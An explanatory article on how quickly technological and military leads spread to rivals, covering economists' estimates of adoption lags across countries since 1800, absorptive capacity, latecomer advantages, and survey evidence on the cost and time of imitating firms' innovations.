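# How quickly technological and military leads diffuse to rivals

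## What a technological lead is and how it reaches a rival

Technology diffusion is the spread of a machine or method from the people who first had it to others. Economists study it because most firms and countries use far more technology than they invent. Military scholars study it because the first country to hold a new weapon has seldom remained the only one. Britain mechanised cotton spinning before its neighbours did, and the United States had the atomic bomb before the Soviet Union. Rivals acquired both, but took very different lengths of time to do so.

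How long a lead lasts largely determines what it is worth. Its holder can use it to win a war or take over a market, and also to make the next advance sooner, so that the gap compounds. There is little time for either if rivals catch up in a few months, but a fairly modest advantage may matter a great deal if they need thirty years. People now ask whether the owner of an AI system could do much with an advantage it provided before rivals copied it.

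### Measuring a lead

A lead (or, from the follower's side, a lag) is the time between the leader reaching a given capability and a follower reaching the same one. Its length depends on the capability chosen. For example, the lag to a country's first prototype of an aircraft can be much shorter than the lag to its hundredth aircraft in service.

Economists who compare whole countries use two narrower measures. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention, anywhere in the world, and its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how widely a country uses the technology once it has arrived. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, plot the logarithm of telephone lines relative to economic output for several countries and find curves of nearly the same shape, some shifted to the right and some shifted down.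 They read the sideways shift as the adoption lag, following Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, and the vertical shift as intensity of use. Taxes, barriers to adoption, scarce credit or a shortage of complements, such as roads for cars, can all lower a country's curve.

Two countries might open their first telephone exchanges in the same year, and so have equal adoption lags, but one might still have a tenth of the other's lines a generation later. The difference between first adopting a technology and using it widely matters between military rivals too, since a country with one working example of a weapon may be a long way from being able to fight with it.

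### Two curves, three years apart

The same gap can also look different depending on whether it is measured in years or in performance. Suppose a leader's capability doubles every three years, and a follower's grows along the same curve exactly three years behind. When the leader is at 100, the follower is at 50. Nine years later, they are at 800 and 400. The lead is still three years and the ratio is still two, but the difference in capability has grown from 50 to 400.

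If capability grows at a steady rate *g* per year and the follower is *D* years behind, the leader's capability is e^(*gD*) times the follower's. The size of the lead therefore depends on the growth rate as well as the lag. If capability grows 2% a year, a three-year lead makes the leader about 6% better, which a rival might hardly notice. If capability doubles every three years, the same lead makes the leader twice as good, and if it doubles every six months, 64 times as good.

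If progress speeds up and the follower stays three years behind, the gap in capability widens, even when measured as a ratio. The ratio can grow even as the lag shrinks. If the lag falls from three years to one while the time it takes capability to double falls from three years to six months, the leader goes from twice as capable as the follower to four times as capable. When a technology matures, progress slows, and a follower three years behind ends up with practically the same machine.

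In Comin and Mestieri's model, a slightly better version of each technology appears at every instant, and a country with an adoption lag of *D* years always works with equipment *D* years behind the best. This is a simplification, because real followers speed up and stall, and a leader's position may affect its own rate of progress.

A self-reinforcing lead is one that speeds up its holder's progress and so widens by itself. In the two-curve picture, the leader's curve gets steeper because the leader is ahead, and both the gap in capability and the lag in years grow.

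The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". He uses the term in discussing whether a leading AI project could outdistance its rivals. How large the lead must be depends on the holder's situation. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 but might not be today.

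### The channels

Followers have roughly six ways of getting a technology that someone else already has, and none of them delivers the whole thing.

Publications are usually the cheapest way for a rival to learn about a technology. Scientific papers report principles and results, and a patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to repeat it. But authors mostly leave out failed attempts and workshop settings, and a firm may prefer not to patent an invention it badly wants to protect.

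A sale gives the buyer a working product, often with a manual and some training. The buyer can use it at once, but an airline that buys a jet does not learn from it how to cast a turbine blade. A licence transfers more knowledge, because the licensor hands over drawings and may send engineers to help start production. The licensor still chooses what to include and can keep the newest version at home. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, lists trade, multinational companies, direct investment and technical communication between countries among the factors that govern how fast a follower realises its potential to catch up.

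Reverse engineering means working out how to make a product by taking an example of it apart. This reveals the product's dimensions, materials and layout, but often little or nothing about the order of the manufacturing steps, the temperatures used or the purity of the inputs. An engineer with only one sample also has trouble telling which dimensions matter and which are accidental.

Espionage can fill some of those gaps. A spy or hacker may steal drawings, test results and production plans, and sometimes records of failed attempts, which save the follower from repeating them. The follower's engineers then have to interpret the material without being able to question the people who wrote it, and they cannot be sure that it is complete or genuine.

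Migrants can spread a technology by answering questions, noticing mistakes and training others. But craftsmen or scientists who emigrate leave behind their colleagues, tools and suppliers, and they rarely know every stage of the process. Their knowledge also starts to go out of date once they leave. The development magazine D+C, summarising a report on how technology spreads in poorer countries, lists contact with migrant communities alongside international trade as a way new technologies first reach a country.

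A follower that rediscovers a technology independently takes nothing from the leader except, perhaps, the knowledge that it is possible. That knowledge can be valuable because it reassures the follower's government or investors that the project is feasible. The follower pays nearly the full cost of development but understands what it has built. Secrecy is a poor defence against independent rediscovery because both sides may be working from the same published science.

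Followers normally use several of these channels at once. A country that steals drawings may also be buying machine tools openly and hiring foreign engineers, so a short lag in a case with famous spies is weak evidence of how much the spies contributed. Their contribution depends on how long the follower would have taken without them, which is always partly guesswork.

### Tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity

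Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, is most often what is missing from documents and samples. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Someone who rides a bicycle well can rarely explain how, and a learner who memorised a perfect explanation would still need to practise.

The economist Ricardo Hausmann extends the idea to whole economies in a passage in Equitable Growth's *Technology* (2014), a think-tank post. He defines know-how as the ability to perform a task, which he says people don't acquire by understanding something. Devices and ideas cross borders easily, so technology should be everywhere by now if it consisted only of them. The post compares technical documents to a cookbook, which helps only people who already know how to cook and are surrounded by others who do.

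Tacit know-how explains a lot, perhaps too easily, since anyone can blame a failed copy on missing know-how after the event. Supporting the claim requires cases in which capable people had the full documents and still could not reproduce the result, which is why sociologists have taken an interest in bomb design, a well-documented craft. Know-how also does not stay tacit forever. Firms write procedures and build machines that do what only a skilled worker could do before, and outsiders can buy the machines.

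A follower also needs absorptive capacity, which is the skills, suppliers and organisation it must have before it can use what it copies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define the term more narrowly, as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows.

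Cohen and Levinthal begin with individuals. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood what the various concepts were for. A firm's ability to learn depends on more than the abilities of its individual members. If only one employee follows outside research and nobody else can understand her reports, the knowledge spreads no further. Cohen and Levinthal think firms build this ability, which they call absorptive capacity, mostly as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing, and sometimes directly, by sending staff for technical training.

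On this view, a firm's research spending produces its own discoveries and also the ability to use other people's, so a firm that wants to free-ride still has to do some research itself. This ability builds up over time, so a firm that stays out of a field early on may be unable to enter it later, or may not notice what it is missing. A follower that has kept working one step behind the leader is much better placed to catch up than one that gave up ten years ago and now wants to buy its way back.

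The psychological evidence concerns individuals. For firms, Cohen and Levinthal rely on earlier studies which found that companies with their own research make better use of outside information. Such companies may well be better run in other ways, which could also explain the finding. Still, it is hard to doubt that prior knowledge matters in extreme cases, since a country without chemists could do very little with the complete plans of a chip factory.

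### Whether latecomers gain from being late

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) studied how continental Europe industrialised after Britain. He argued that a backward country does not simply retrace the leader's path, and that its industry may grow at a different speed because it is backward. Economists call this the advantage of backwardness. Lin (2016), in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, explains that a latecomer can borrow from a large backlog of innovations and adopt the latest technology without resistance from users of the old one.

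In the review essay *Alexander Gerschenkron*, Fishlow (2003) explains Gerschenkron's view that latecomers found substitutes for the things the leader had and they lacked. Large banks supplied the capital that German industry needed, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state played a larger role. The more backward the country, the more it relied on borrowed technology and the more suddenly its growth began.

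In Abramovitz's account, a leader that replaces a twenty-year-old machine with a new one gains twenty years of progress. A follower's twenty-year-old machine was already obsolete when installed, so replacing it with the best available brings a larger gain. The follower's gains shrink as it catches up.

He tested this on figures for 16 countries from the economic historian Angus Maddison, correlating each country's rank in output per hour worked at the start of a period with its rank in growth afterwards. A value of −1 would mean that the countries grew in exactly the reverse order of their starting levels. The correlation was −0.97 over 1870–1979, but it varied across shorter periods. It was −0.32 for 1870–1890, +0.48 for 1938–1950, when the poorer countries tended to grow more slowly, and −0.92 for 1950–1979. All 16 countries had become rich by the end, which biases the result in favour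 of the hypothesis, because a country that started poor and stayed poor could not have been in the sample.

Lin finds that, across the wider world, backwardness has been closer to a disadvantage. Between 1950 and 2008 only 28 economies in his main table raised their income per head relative to the American level by more than 10 percentage points. South Korea went from 9% of that level to 63%. Many of the others were in Western Europe and had not been far behind, and a few were small oil producers. Outside this group, Venezuela fell from 78% to 34%. Most developing countries had tried to catch up after the Second World War by using the state to push capital into heavy industry, much as Gerschenkron's latecomers had. Lin reports that they typically got a burst of investment-led growth, followed by long stagnation and frequent crises.

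Income per head is a rough proxy for technology, since oil prices and wars also affect it. But the pattern fits the objection that most latecomers lack the means to copy. Abramovitz had already allowed for this objection with what he called "social capability", roughly a country's technical competence and its commercial, financial and political institutions. He wrote that a country has the most room for rapid growth when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He also admitted that nobody knew quite what social capability was or how to measure it, which makes the amended hypothesis hard to refute.

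*Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) combines both views in one model. Firms in countries behind the frontier can improve quickly by adopting existing technology, but weak schooling, poor management and barriers to adoption slow them down. In the long run every country grows at the same rate as the frontier. If a country grew more slowly, the widening gap would make copying easier and its growth would speed up. If it grew faster, it would have less left to copy and would slow down. Low absorptive capacity therefore keeps a country permanently further behind, but the gap does not widen forever. The result resembles the two parallel curves, with the follower's abilities setting the distance between them.

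The model describes whole economies over decades and may not apply to a state trying to acquire one weapon. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) disputes the common assumption among international relations scholars that rising powers can close a military gap cheaply by free-riding on the leader's research. It argues that weapons have become so much more complex since the second industrial revolution that the added difficulty of imitating them cancels out the help followers get from globalisation and better communications. If so, skills and suppliers that would once have been enough to copy the best weapons no longer are, and lags could lengthen even as information moves faster.

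## When technologies arrived in each country, from 1800 to today

Civilian technologies now reach other countries much sooner than they did in the nineteenth century. The main evidence is economists' estimates of when steamships, telephones, computers and other inventions arrived in each country. Few countries recorded when a technology was first used, but many kept annual figures on its later use, and the economists estimate the arrival date from those figures.

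### Reading an arrival date from a curve

Comin and Hobijn studied the use of 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003, with measures such as the tonnage of steam and motor ships, the number of telegrams sent and the amount of electricity generated. They inferred when each technology arrived in a country from how its curve of use bends over time.

The reasoning starts from the idea that a technology is a growing family of versions, each a little better than the last. Each new version adds a lot when a country has only a few and little once it has many, so use grows quickly at first and then settles to a steady rate. A country whose usage curve is still steep when another's has flattened probably started later.

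The equation they fit is

*m* = *β*₁ + *y* + *β*₂*t* + *β*₃[0.3 ln(*t* − *T*) − 0.7(*y* − *l*)]

Here *m* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year *t*, *y* is the logarithm of the country's total output, *y* − *l* is the logarithm of its output per head, and *T* is the year the technology arrived. The 0.3 and 0.7 come from earlier research on price mark-ups and on labour's share of income. *β*₁ moves the whole curve up or down, so it captures differences in how heavily countries use the technology, while *T* affects only the curve's bend. The term ln(*t* − *T*) rises by about 0.1 a year ten years after arrival and by 0.02 a year fifty years after arrival.

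Comin and Hobijn first fit the equation to American data, which they consider the most reliable, to estimate *β*₂ and *β*₃. They assume that these two values are the same in every country. For each other country, they find the *β*₁ and *T* that best fit its data, then subtract the year of invention from *T* to get the adoption lag. They discard any estimate that has a large margin of error or puts the arrival more than ten years before the invention, which leaves about two thirds of their 1,278 estimates.

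The steamship lags are measured from 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent. Steamships are estimated to have arrived in the United States in 1813 (a lag of 25 years), Argentina in 1868 (80 years), Japan in 1901 (113 years) and Nigeria in 1959 (171 years). Japan had more steamship tonnage than Argentina relative to the size of its economy, but its estimated arrival date is later because its curve was steeper.

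These dates are estimates of when each technology's spread began, chosen to best fit the later figures. Japan, for example, owned steamships well before its estimated date of 1901. The fit for Japan is also poor, because the Second World War destroyed most of its merchant fleet and the model cannot represent that. Comin and Hobijn also estimate that passenger railways reached Britain five years later than the average country, although Britain opened the first regular service in 1825. The likely reason is that the British figures miss the early years, a gap that Comin and Mestieri report in their own data.

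The assumption that curves bend the same way in every country has better support. When Comin and Mestieri let the bend differ between countries, they could not reject a common bend in 94% of cases. The method seems good enough for averages over many countries, but a single date could easily be wrong by decades.

### How long the lags were

Comin and Hobijn estimate an average adoption lag of 45 years in the published version of their study. Their 2008 draft has an average of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. The draft's averages for individual technologies are 118 years for steamships, 101 for passenger railways, 54 for telephones, 46 for cars, 34 for passenger aviation, 14 for personal computers and 8 for the internet.

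Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries account for 18%. Another 11% can't be assigned to either one alone, because the data cover different countries for different technologies, and the rest is unexplained. When one technology was invented ten years later than another, its lag was on average 4.3 years shorter. This trend is almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or post-war globalisation.

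Part of this acceleration arises because the data end in 2003. The study dates the internet from 1983, so no country could have a recorded lag longer than 20 years, and countries that had not yet adopted it are left out of the average. This can't explain the whole trend, since steamships and cars both had more than a century to spread, and cars still reached countries much sooner after their invention than steamships did.

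Countries' relative speed of adoption also changed over time, and a long lag in one generation of technology did not always lead to a long lag in the next. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries did. Latin America adopted the older technologies faster than average and the newer ones more slowly than average. Comin and Hobijn did not try to explain why lags differ.

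### Earlier arrival, lighter use

Comin and Mestieri extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the spinning mule of 1779 to the internet. They found an average adoption lag of 42 years. They also estimated intensity of use from the height of each adoption curve, after allowing for income and arrival date.

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shortened everywhere, but faster outside the West. For 17 countries classed as Western, including Japan, a fitted trend implies a lag of about 37 years for a technology invented in 1820, 20 years for one invented in 1900 and 11 years for one invented in 1983. For other countries, the corresponding estimates are 79, 34 and 14 years. The gap between the two groups therefore fell from about 42 years to about three.

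The gap in how intensively Western and other countries used technologies widened over the same period. Countries outside the West used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and the trend implies only about 24% for one invented in 1983. The trend explains only 11% of the variation in the individual estimates.

Two comparisons in Comin and Mestieri's 2013 working paper show adoption lags shrinking and gaps in use widening. Indonesia's adoption curve for steamships runs 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers runs only 11 years behind the United States'. The vertical gaps between the curves are 0.9 and 1.6 in logarithms, which means that, relative to income, Indonesia eventually used about 40% as much steamship tonnage as Britain, and Vietnam about 20% as many computers as the United States.

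Comin and Mestieri then asked how much of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries these patterns could explain. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the gap grew by a factor of about 3.9. They put their estimated lags and intensities into a model of economic growth in which the best available technology starts improving much faster in 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine. In the model, each country benefits from new technologies only once they arrive, and only to the extent that it uses them. The modeled gap grows by a factor of 2.95, or 75% of the actual increase.

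In runs of the model that include only some of the changes, arrival lags account for about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, faster arrival in poor countries pushed incomes closer together. If intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the ratio of Western to non-Western income in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. So, according to the model, the gap kept growing after 1900 because poor countries used the new technologies less, even though they were getting them sooner.

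The 75% estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The 2013 version gave 80%, which fell to 67% when Comin and Mestieri stopped assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. Comin and Mestieri also don't explain why intensity of use diverged. Weak schooling or bad government could have held back both income and the use of machines, in which case adding machines alone might not raise income much.

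### Usage lags

*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) combines the two measures into a usage lag for ten technologies in 185 countries, with the United States as the benchmark. A country's usage lag is the number of years since Americans used the technology as much per head as that country does.

In 1950 South Korea produced about as much electricity per head as the United States had in 1902, a usage lag of 48 years. In 2002 its lag in personal computers was two years. Ireland's lags were 36 years for electricity in 1950 and five for computers in 2002. Both countries were exceptions, since those furthest behind in electricity in 1950 were generally also furthest behind in computers in 2002. South Korea was at war for half of 1950, which may have made its 1950 lag look worse.

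Comin and colleagues apply the same measure to income per head and find that France and Japan were 14 years behind the United States in 2000, and Mexico 60 years behind. These figures describe living standards rather than any one technology.

A usage lag can reflect late arrival or light use. In 1970, 32 of the 112 countries with data had no more cars per head than the United States had in 1908, but this doesn't mean that cars reached them 62 years late. The measure also relies on the United States being ahead, but in 2000, people in 28 of 145 countries used mobile phones more than Americans did.

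### The newest technologies

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper, applies Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo add electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). The average lag is 41 years, and they estimate that developing economies use the technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

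The 53% is probably too high because it appears to average all 1,275 estimates, including 347 for advanced economies. In a separate regression that distinguishes the two groups, Fink and colleagues get 44% for developing economies. Comin and Mestieri's headline figure, 47% of the Western level, seems to have the same problem.

The average lag is six years for the internet, eight for 2G, seven for 3G and two for 4G. Clean energy took much longer, with 23 years for wind power, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. These lags depend heavily on the date chosen for the invention. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype city car, but hardly anyone could buy a practical electric car for decades afterwards.

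The estimates for mobile networks and electric cars are also open to doubt, because they may partly reflect when record-keeping began. The figures for electric cars begin in 2010, exactly 37 years after 1973. For 2G, 3G and 4G, too, the median estimate falls within a year of the start of the data.

Fink and colleagues find that developing economies used 2G at 110% of the advanced level, 3G at 98% and 4G at 135%. They read this as evidence that poor countries skipped fixed telephone lines and went straight to mobile, and that the old divergence in intensity may have reversed for technologies invented since 1990. But these networks are the only post-1990 technologies in their sample, and the figures measure how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage also can't exceed 100% of the population, so poor countries were bound to narrow the gap once rich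 ones had covered nearly everyone. For the internet, where the data are for users, the average intensity across all countries was about 44% of the advanced level. The evidence for a reversal is therefore weak, at least for use.

### Rich countries compared with each other

None of these averages measures how quickly technology spreads between rivals. In Comin and Mestieri's sample, two thirds of the country-technology pairs belong to countries in the poorest third of the world, and only 22% to Western countries. A lag counted from invention also includes the years the leader needed to put the technology to use, such as the 25 years the United States needed for steamships.

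Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft gives separate estimates for the United States, Britain, Japan and the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The table shows how many years after the United States each technology arrived in the others. A negative number means it arrived earlier.

| Technology (year of invention) | Britain | Japan | Other OECD, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships (1788) | 17 | 88 | 43 |
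| Telegraph (1835) | −19 | 4 | −1 |
| Telephone (1876) | 18 | 16 | 24 |
| Electricity (1882) | −6 | 5 | 12 |
| Cars (1885) | 0 | 15 | 18 |
| Passenger aviation (1903) | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| Oxygen steelmaking (1950) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Personal computers (1973) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Mobile phones (1973) | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Internet (1983) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Except for steamships, the gaps are far shorter than 45 years. They are often 15 or 20 years for the other nineteenth-century inventions, and at most six years for technologies invented since 1950. The method is too rough for differences of a year or two to mean much. Still, as a single benchmark for how far a rich country trails the leader in an ordinary modern technology, a few years would be a much better guess than several decades.

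Even this benchmark may not apply to a technology that its owner wants to keep from rivals. Comin and Mestieri chose technologies that had spread widely enough to leave records in both rich and poor countries, so their sample excludes inventions that failed or stayed in a few hands. None of the 31 technologies in the WIPO paper is a weapon, and their makers generally wanted to sell them abroad. The figures also measure use rather than the ability to manufacture, so a country counts as having adopted aviation once its airlines carry passengers, even if it imported the aircraft.

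### Generative AI

Generative AI spread faster than any technology in these datasets. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of global traffic at launch, about 25% a month later and roughly 20% after that. By mid-2023, ChatGPT alone had about 500 million unique users a month, equal to 12.5% of the world's workforce.

The spread of chatbots was mostly a spread of access. Anyone with an internet connection could try one if the company offered it in their country, and no one had to build a network or import a machine first. In counts of monthly users, a person who asked one question counts the same as a programmer who used the chatbot all day.

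The United States had 20% of the traffic but only about 4% of the world's population, so use per head was still much higher there than in the rest of the world, even after the technology had reached most countries. Part of the difference must come from lower internet use in poorer countries. The traffic figures are also three years old and don't show how much of the use was for work. They measure use of the models, not the lag between the companies that develop them.

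## What it costs one firm to copy another

A country can adopt a technology by importing it, but a company that wants to compete with the inventor has to make the product itself. Economists who surveyed firms found that imitators needed, on average, about two thirds as much money and time as the inventor, though some copies cost more to develop than the original.

### Forty-eight products

The best-known figures come from *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981), which covers 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. The products were chosen more or less at random from the recent products of major firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what imitation would require.

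They counted everything an imitator spent to bring its version to market, including research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment and the start of production and marketing. If the original had a patent, they included the cost of inventing around it. They measured time from the start of the imitator's applied research to its first sale. The figures cover only legal imitation, not theft.

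Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that imitation cost 65% as much as innovation on average and took 70% as long. These averages are a rather poor guide to any particular product because costs and times varied widely. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what innovation cost. For about half, it took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had needed.

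For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better than the originals. In many of these cases, the innovator knew more about the field than its rivals because it had long experience making related products, and its patents did not disclose this tacit knowledge.

In *R&D and Innovation* (1984), Mansfield attributes much of the variation in the cost of copying to three things: the share of the innovator's spending that went to research, whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented. An imitator can often skip part of the research because it can see from the finished product what works, but it still has to equip a factory.

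Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch. Products that were cheap to copy, relative to their original cost, were more likely to attract an imitator in that time. Firms kept introducing new products anyway. Some had advantages, such as a well-known brand, that discouraged imitators, but more often they expected to profit even if rivals appeared within a few years.

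### What a patent adds

The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of only 11%. The median was about 30% for prescription drugs, 10% for chemicals and 7% for electronics and machinery. Once a drug is on sale, a competitor can often work out its composition quickly and cheaply, so the patent is the main barrier to copying it.

Mansfield gives estimates of how much a patent added to the cost of copying 33 products. It added less than 20% for 23 of them, but at least doubled the cost for six. Firms thought that about half the patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months, and that about 15% had delayed it by four years or more. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the firm would have had to publish what it was keeping secret.

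Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, ranked industries in the same order using a larger survey, and found somewhat bigger effects. They estimated that patents added 40 percentage points to the cost of copying a drug, 25 to 30 for chemicals and 7 to 15 for electronics. They think patents work well for chemicals because it is easy to prove that two molecules are identical, while lawyers can argue for years over whether two machines work the same way. They also quote the 1981 study as finding a 20-point effect for chemicals, twice the figure in Mansfield's own summary, so the chemicals number is less certain than the others.

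### What executives in 130 industries thought

Levin and colleagues surveyed 650 research executives across 130 lines of manufacturing. They asked how long it would typically take a firm to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market, and what it would cost as a share of the innovator's research and development (R&D) spending. For new products, the table gives the share of industries whose median answer passed each threshold. Industries where respondents thought timely duplication was impossible count as passing every threshold.

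| Kind of product | Copy costs over half the original R&D | Copy costs more than the original R&D | Copy takes over a year | Copy takes over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 96% | 33% | 94% | 44% |
| Major, unpatented | 86% | 9% | 81% | 12% |
| Typical, patented | 84% | 9% | 66% | 10% |
| Typical, unpatented | 47% | 4% | 34% | 4% |

A firm could copy a competitor's everyday improvement within a year in most industries, but a major patented product took more than three years to copy in nearly half of them. Results were similar for new manufacturing processes, which were usually slightly slower and more expensive to copy than products.

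These are opinions about typical cases, and executives in the same industry often disagreed about costs, so much that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1% level. Their answers about time differed more consistently between industries.

Levin and colleagues also asked how many firms could copy an innovation. The most common answer was three to five for a major innovation and six to ten for a typical one. Most companies in an industry apparently could not copy its leader's best work.

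### How soon rivals find out

An imitator can start only once it knows there is something to imitate. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to estimate how long rivals take to find out. On average, they learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Levin and colleagues cite the same study for a slightly shorter range of six to twelve months for products in nine of the ten industries surveyed.

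Suppose an innovator needs five years from its first research to launch. An imitator that takes 70% as long needs three and a half years. If it starts on the day the innovator launches, its own product comes out three and a half years later. If it first spends six to twelve months working out how the original operates, the lag grows to four to four and a half years.

The lead may disappear if the imitator starts when the innovator's decision leaks. If the innovator commits to the product at the beginning and the news gets out 12 to 18 months later, the imitator finishes four and a half to five years after the innovator began. It then launches on the same day as the innovator or up to six months earlier.

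That is probably too favourable to the imitator. A firm normally does some research before deciding to develop a product. If the decision comes two years into the project, it leaks at three to three and a half years, and the imitator ends up one and a half to two years behind. The imitator also learns from the leak only what its rival is working on, and without a finished product to examine, it may need more than 70% of the innovator's time.

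More generally, if the innovator takes *T* years and the imitator starts *s* years after it and takes *r* times as long, the lag is

*s* + *rT* − *T*

An imitator that starts when the product launches will lag by *rT*, where *T* is the innovator's development time and *r* is the imitator's development time as a fraction of *T*. In the sample, *r* was between 0.4 and 1 for about half of the 48 products, which means a lag of two to five years on a five-year project. If a project takes less than a year, the product will usually be on sale before news of the decision to develop it gets out, so early leaks don't help the imitator much.

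In the survey by Levin and colleagues, the most common estimate for copying a major unpatented product was one to three years. If imitators need 70% of the innovator's time, the original projects took roughly one and a half to four years, so five years is on the long side for an original project.

### Secrecy and head starts

Firms mostly protected their innovations by being early and staying ahead. Levin and colleagues asked executives to rate methods of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new products, sales and service efforts scored 5.6, lead time 5.4 and patents used to prevent copying 4.3. Secrecy scored only 3.6 for products, which customers have to see. It scored 4.3 for manufacturing processes, higher than patents, because firms can keep those hidden inside the factory.

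How highly an industry rated lead time was almost unrelated to how slow or expensive its innovations were to copy. Levin and colleagues think this makes sense, since a head start can be profitable even when duplication is quick and cheap. By the time a copy arrives, the first seller may already have customers, a service network and lower production costs.

The executives rated independent R&D as the best way to learn about a rival's product, ahead of reverse engineering, licensing and hiring the rival's researchers. That fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that firms need to do research themselves before they can use other people's.

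*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey that asked 1,478 American R&D laboratories what share of their innovations each method of protection had been effective for. The laboratories rated secrecy and lead time each effective for just over half of their product innovations, and patents the least effective of the main methods. For manufacturing processes, they rated secrecy clearly the most effective.

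The main change was that secrecy became more important for protecting products. Cohen and colleagues compared their 1994 data on large firms in 33 industries with a 1983 survey of the same industries by Levin and colleagues. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31.

The two surveys used different questions and scales, which could explain some of the change. But in a smaller National Science Foundation survey in 1995, which used a scale like the older one, secrecy also ranked just behind lead time. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the rise. If firms were guarding their products more closely, information may have taken longer to leak in the 1990s than the 12 to 18 months of the earlier study, though none of these surveys measured that.

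### Japanese and American imitators

The cost of copying also depends on which firm is doing it. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (1988), Mansfield compared 30 pairs of Japanese and American firms, matched by industry and approximate size. Each firm reported the average time and money it spent on new products introduced between 1975 and 1985, with separate figures for products based largely on its own technology and those based largely on technology developed elsewhere.

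When Japanese firms used outside technology, they took about 25% less time and spent about 50% less than when they used their own. American firms saved almost nothing overall, because they saved during development but then spent as much or more getting the product to market. Japanese and American firms were about equally fast and cheap when they used their own technology, so Japan's advantage was confined to outside technology.

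Mansfield attributes part of this to what the firms did with the borrowed technology. Japanese firms were more likely to make significant technical changes to a product and cut its production cost, while American firms spent heavily on marketing it. In a separate sample of 100 firms, the Japanese spent almost twice as large a share of their innovation costs on tooling and factories as the Americans, who spent almost twice as large a share on preparing the market.

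The American result does not necessarily contradict the 1981 study, in which imitators saved about a third, because the two studies made different comparisons. The 1981 study compared the cost of making a product first with the cost of imitating the same product. The 1988 study compared each firm's products based on outside technology with those it developed itself, and outside technology includes more than rivals' products. A firm may also choose outside technology for projects that it would find hard to do alone. This problem affects the comparison between countries less, although Japanese and American firms may have borrowed for different sorts of project.

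Industrial robots were largely an American invention, but they spread faster among Japanese firms. Mansfield found that half of an industry's major potential users had adopted robots within about eight years of the first firm in Japan, compared with about 12 years in the United States. He found that Japan's later start, which let its firms learn from earlier users abroad, explained the whole difference.

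### Whether the old ratios still hold

The 65% and 70% figures are more than forty years old and come from 48 products in four industries. The 1983 survey roughly supports them. In the median industry, the estimated cost of copying a major unpatented product was 51% to 75% of the original R&D cost. The two sources are only loosely comparable because the 1981 study included factories and marketing in both the original cost and the cost of copying, while the survey compared the cost of copying with R&D alone.

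*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later working paper, uses citations to measure how ideas spread. For the same companies and with the same method, the most common lag before other firms cited an idea was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Because these are citation lags, they cannot confirm or replace the 70% figure, but they suggest that lags of a few years between firms remained ordinary.

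The ratios still seem a reasonable first guess for a manufactured product when the imitator already works in the same field. They are a much weaker guide to products such as software, which barely need the factories and tooling that made up a large part of imitation costs in 1981.

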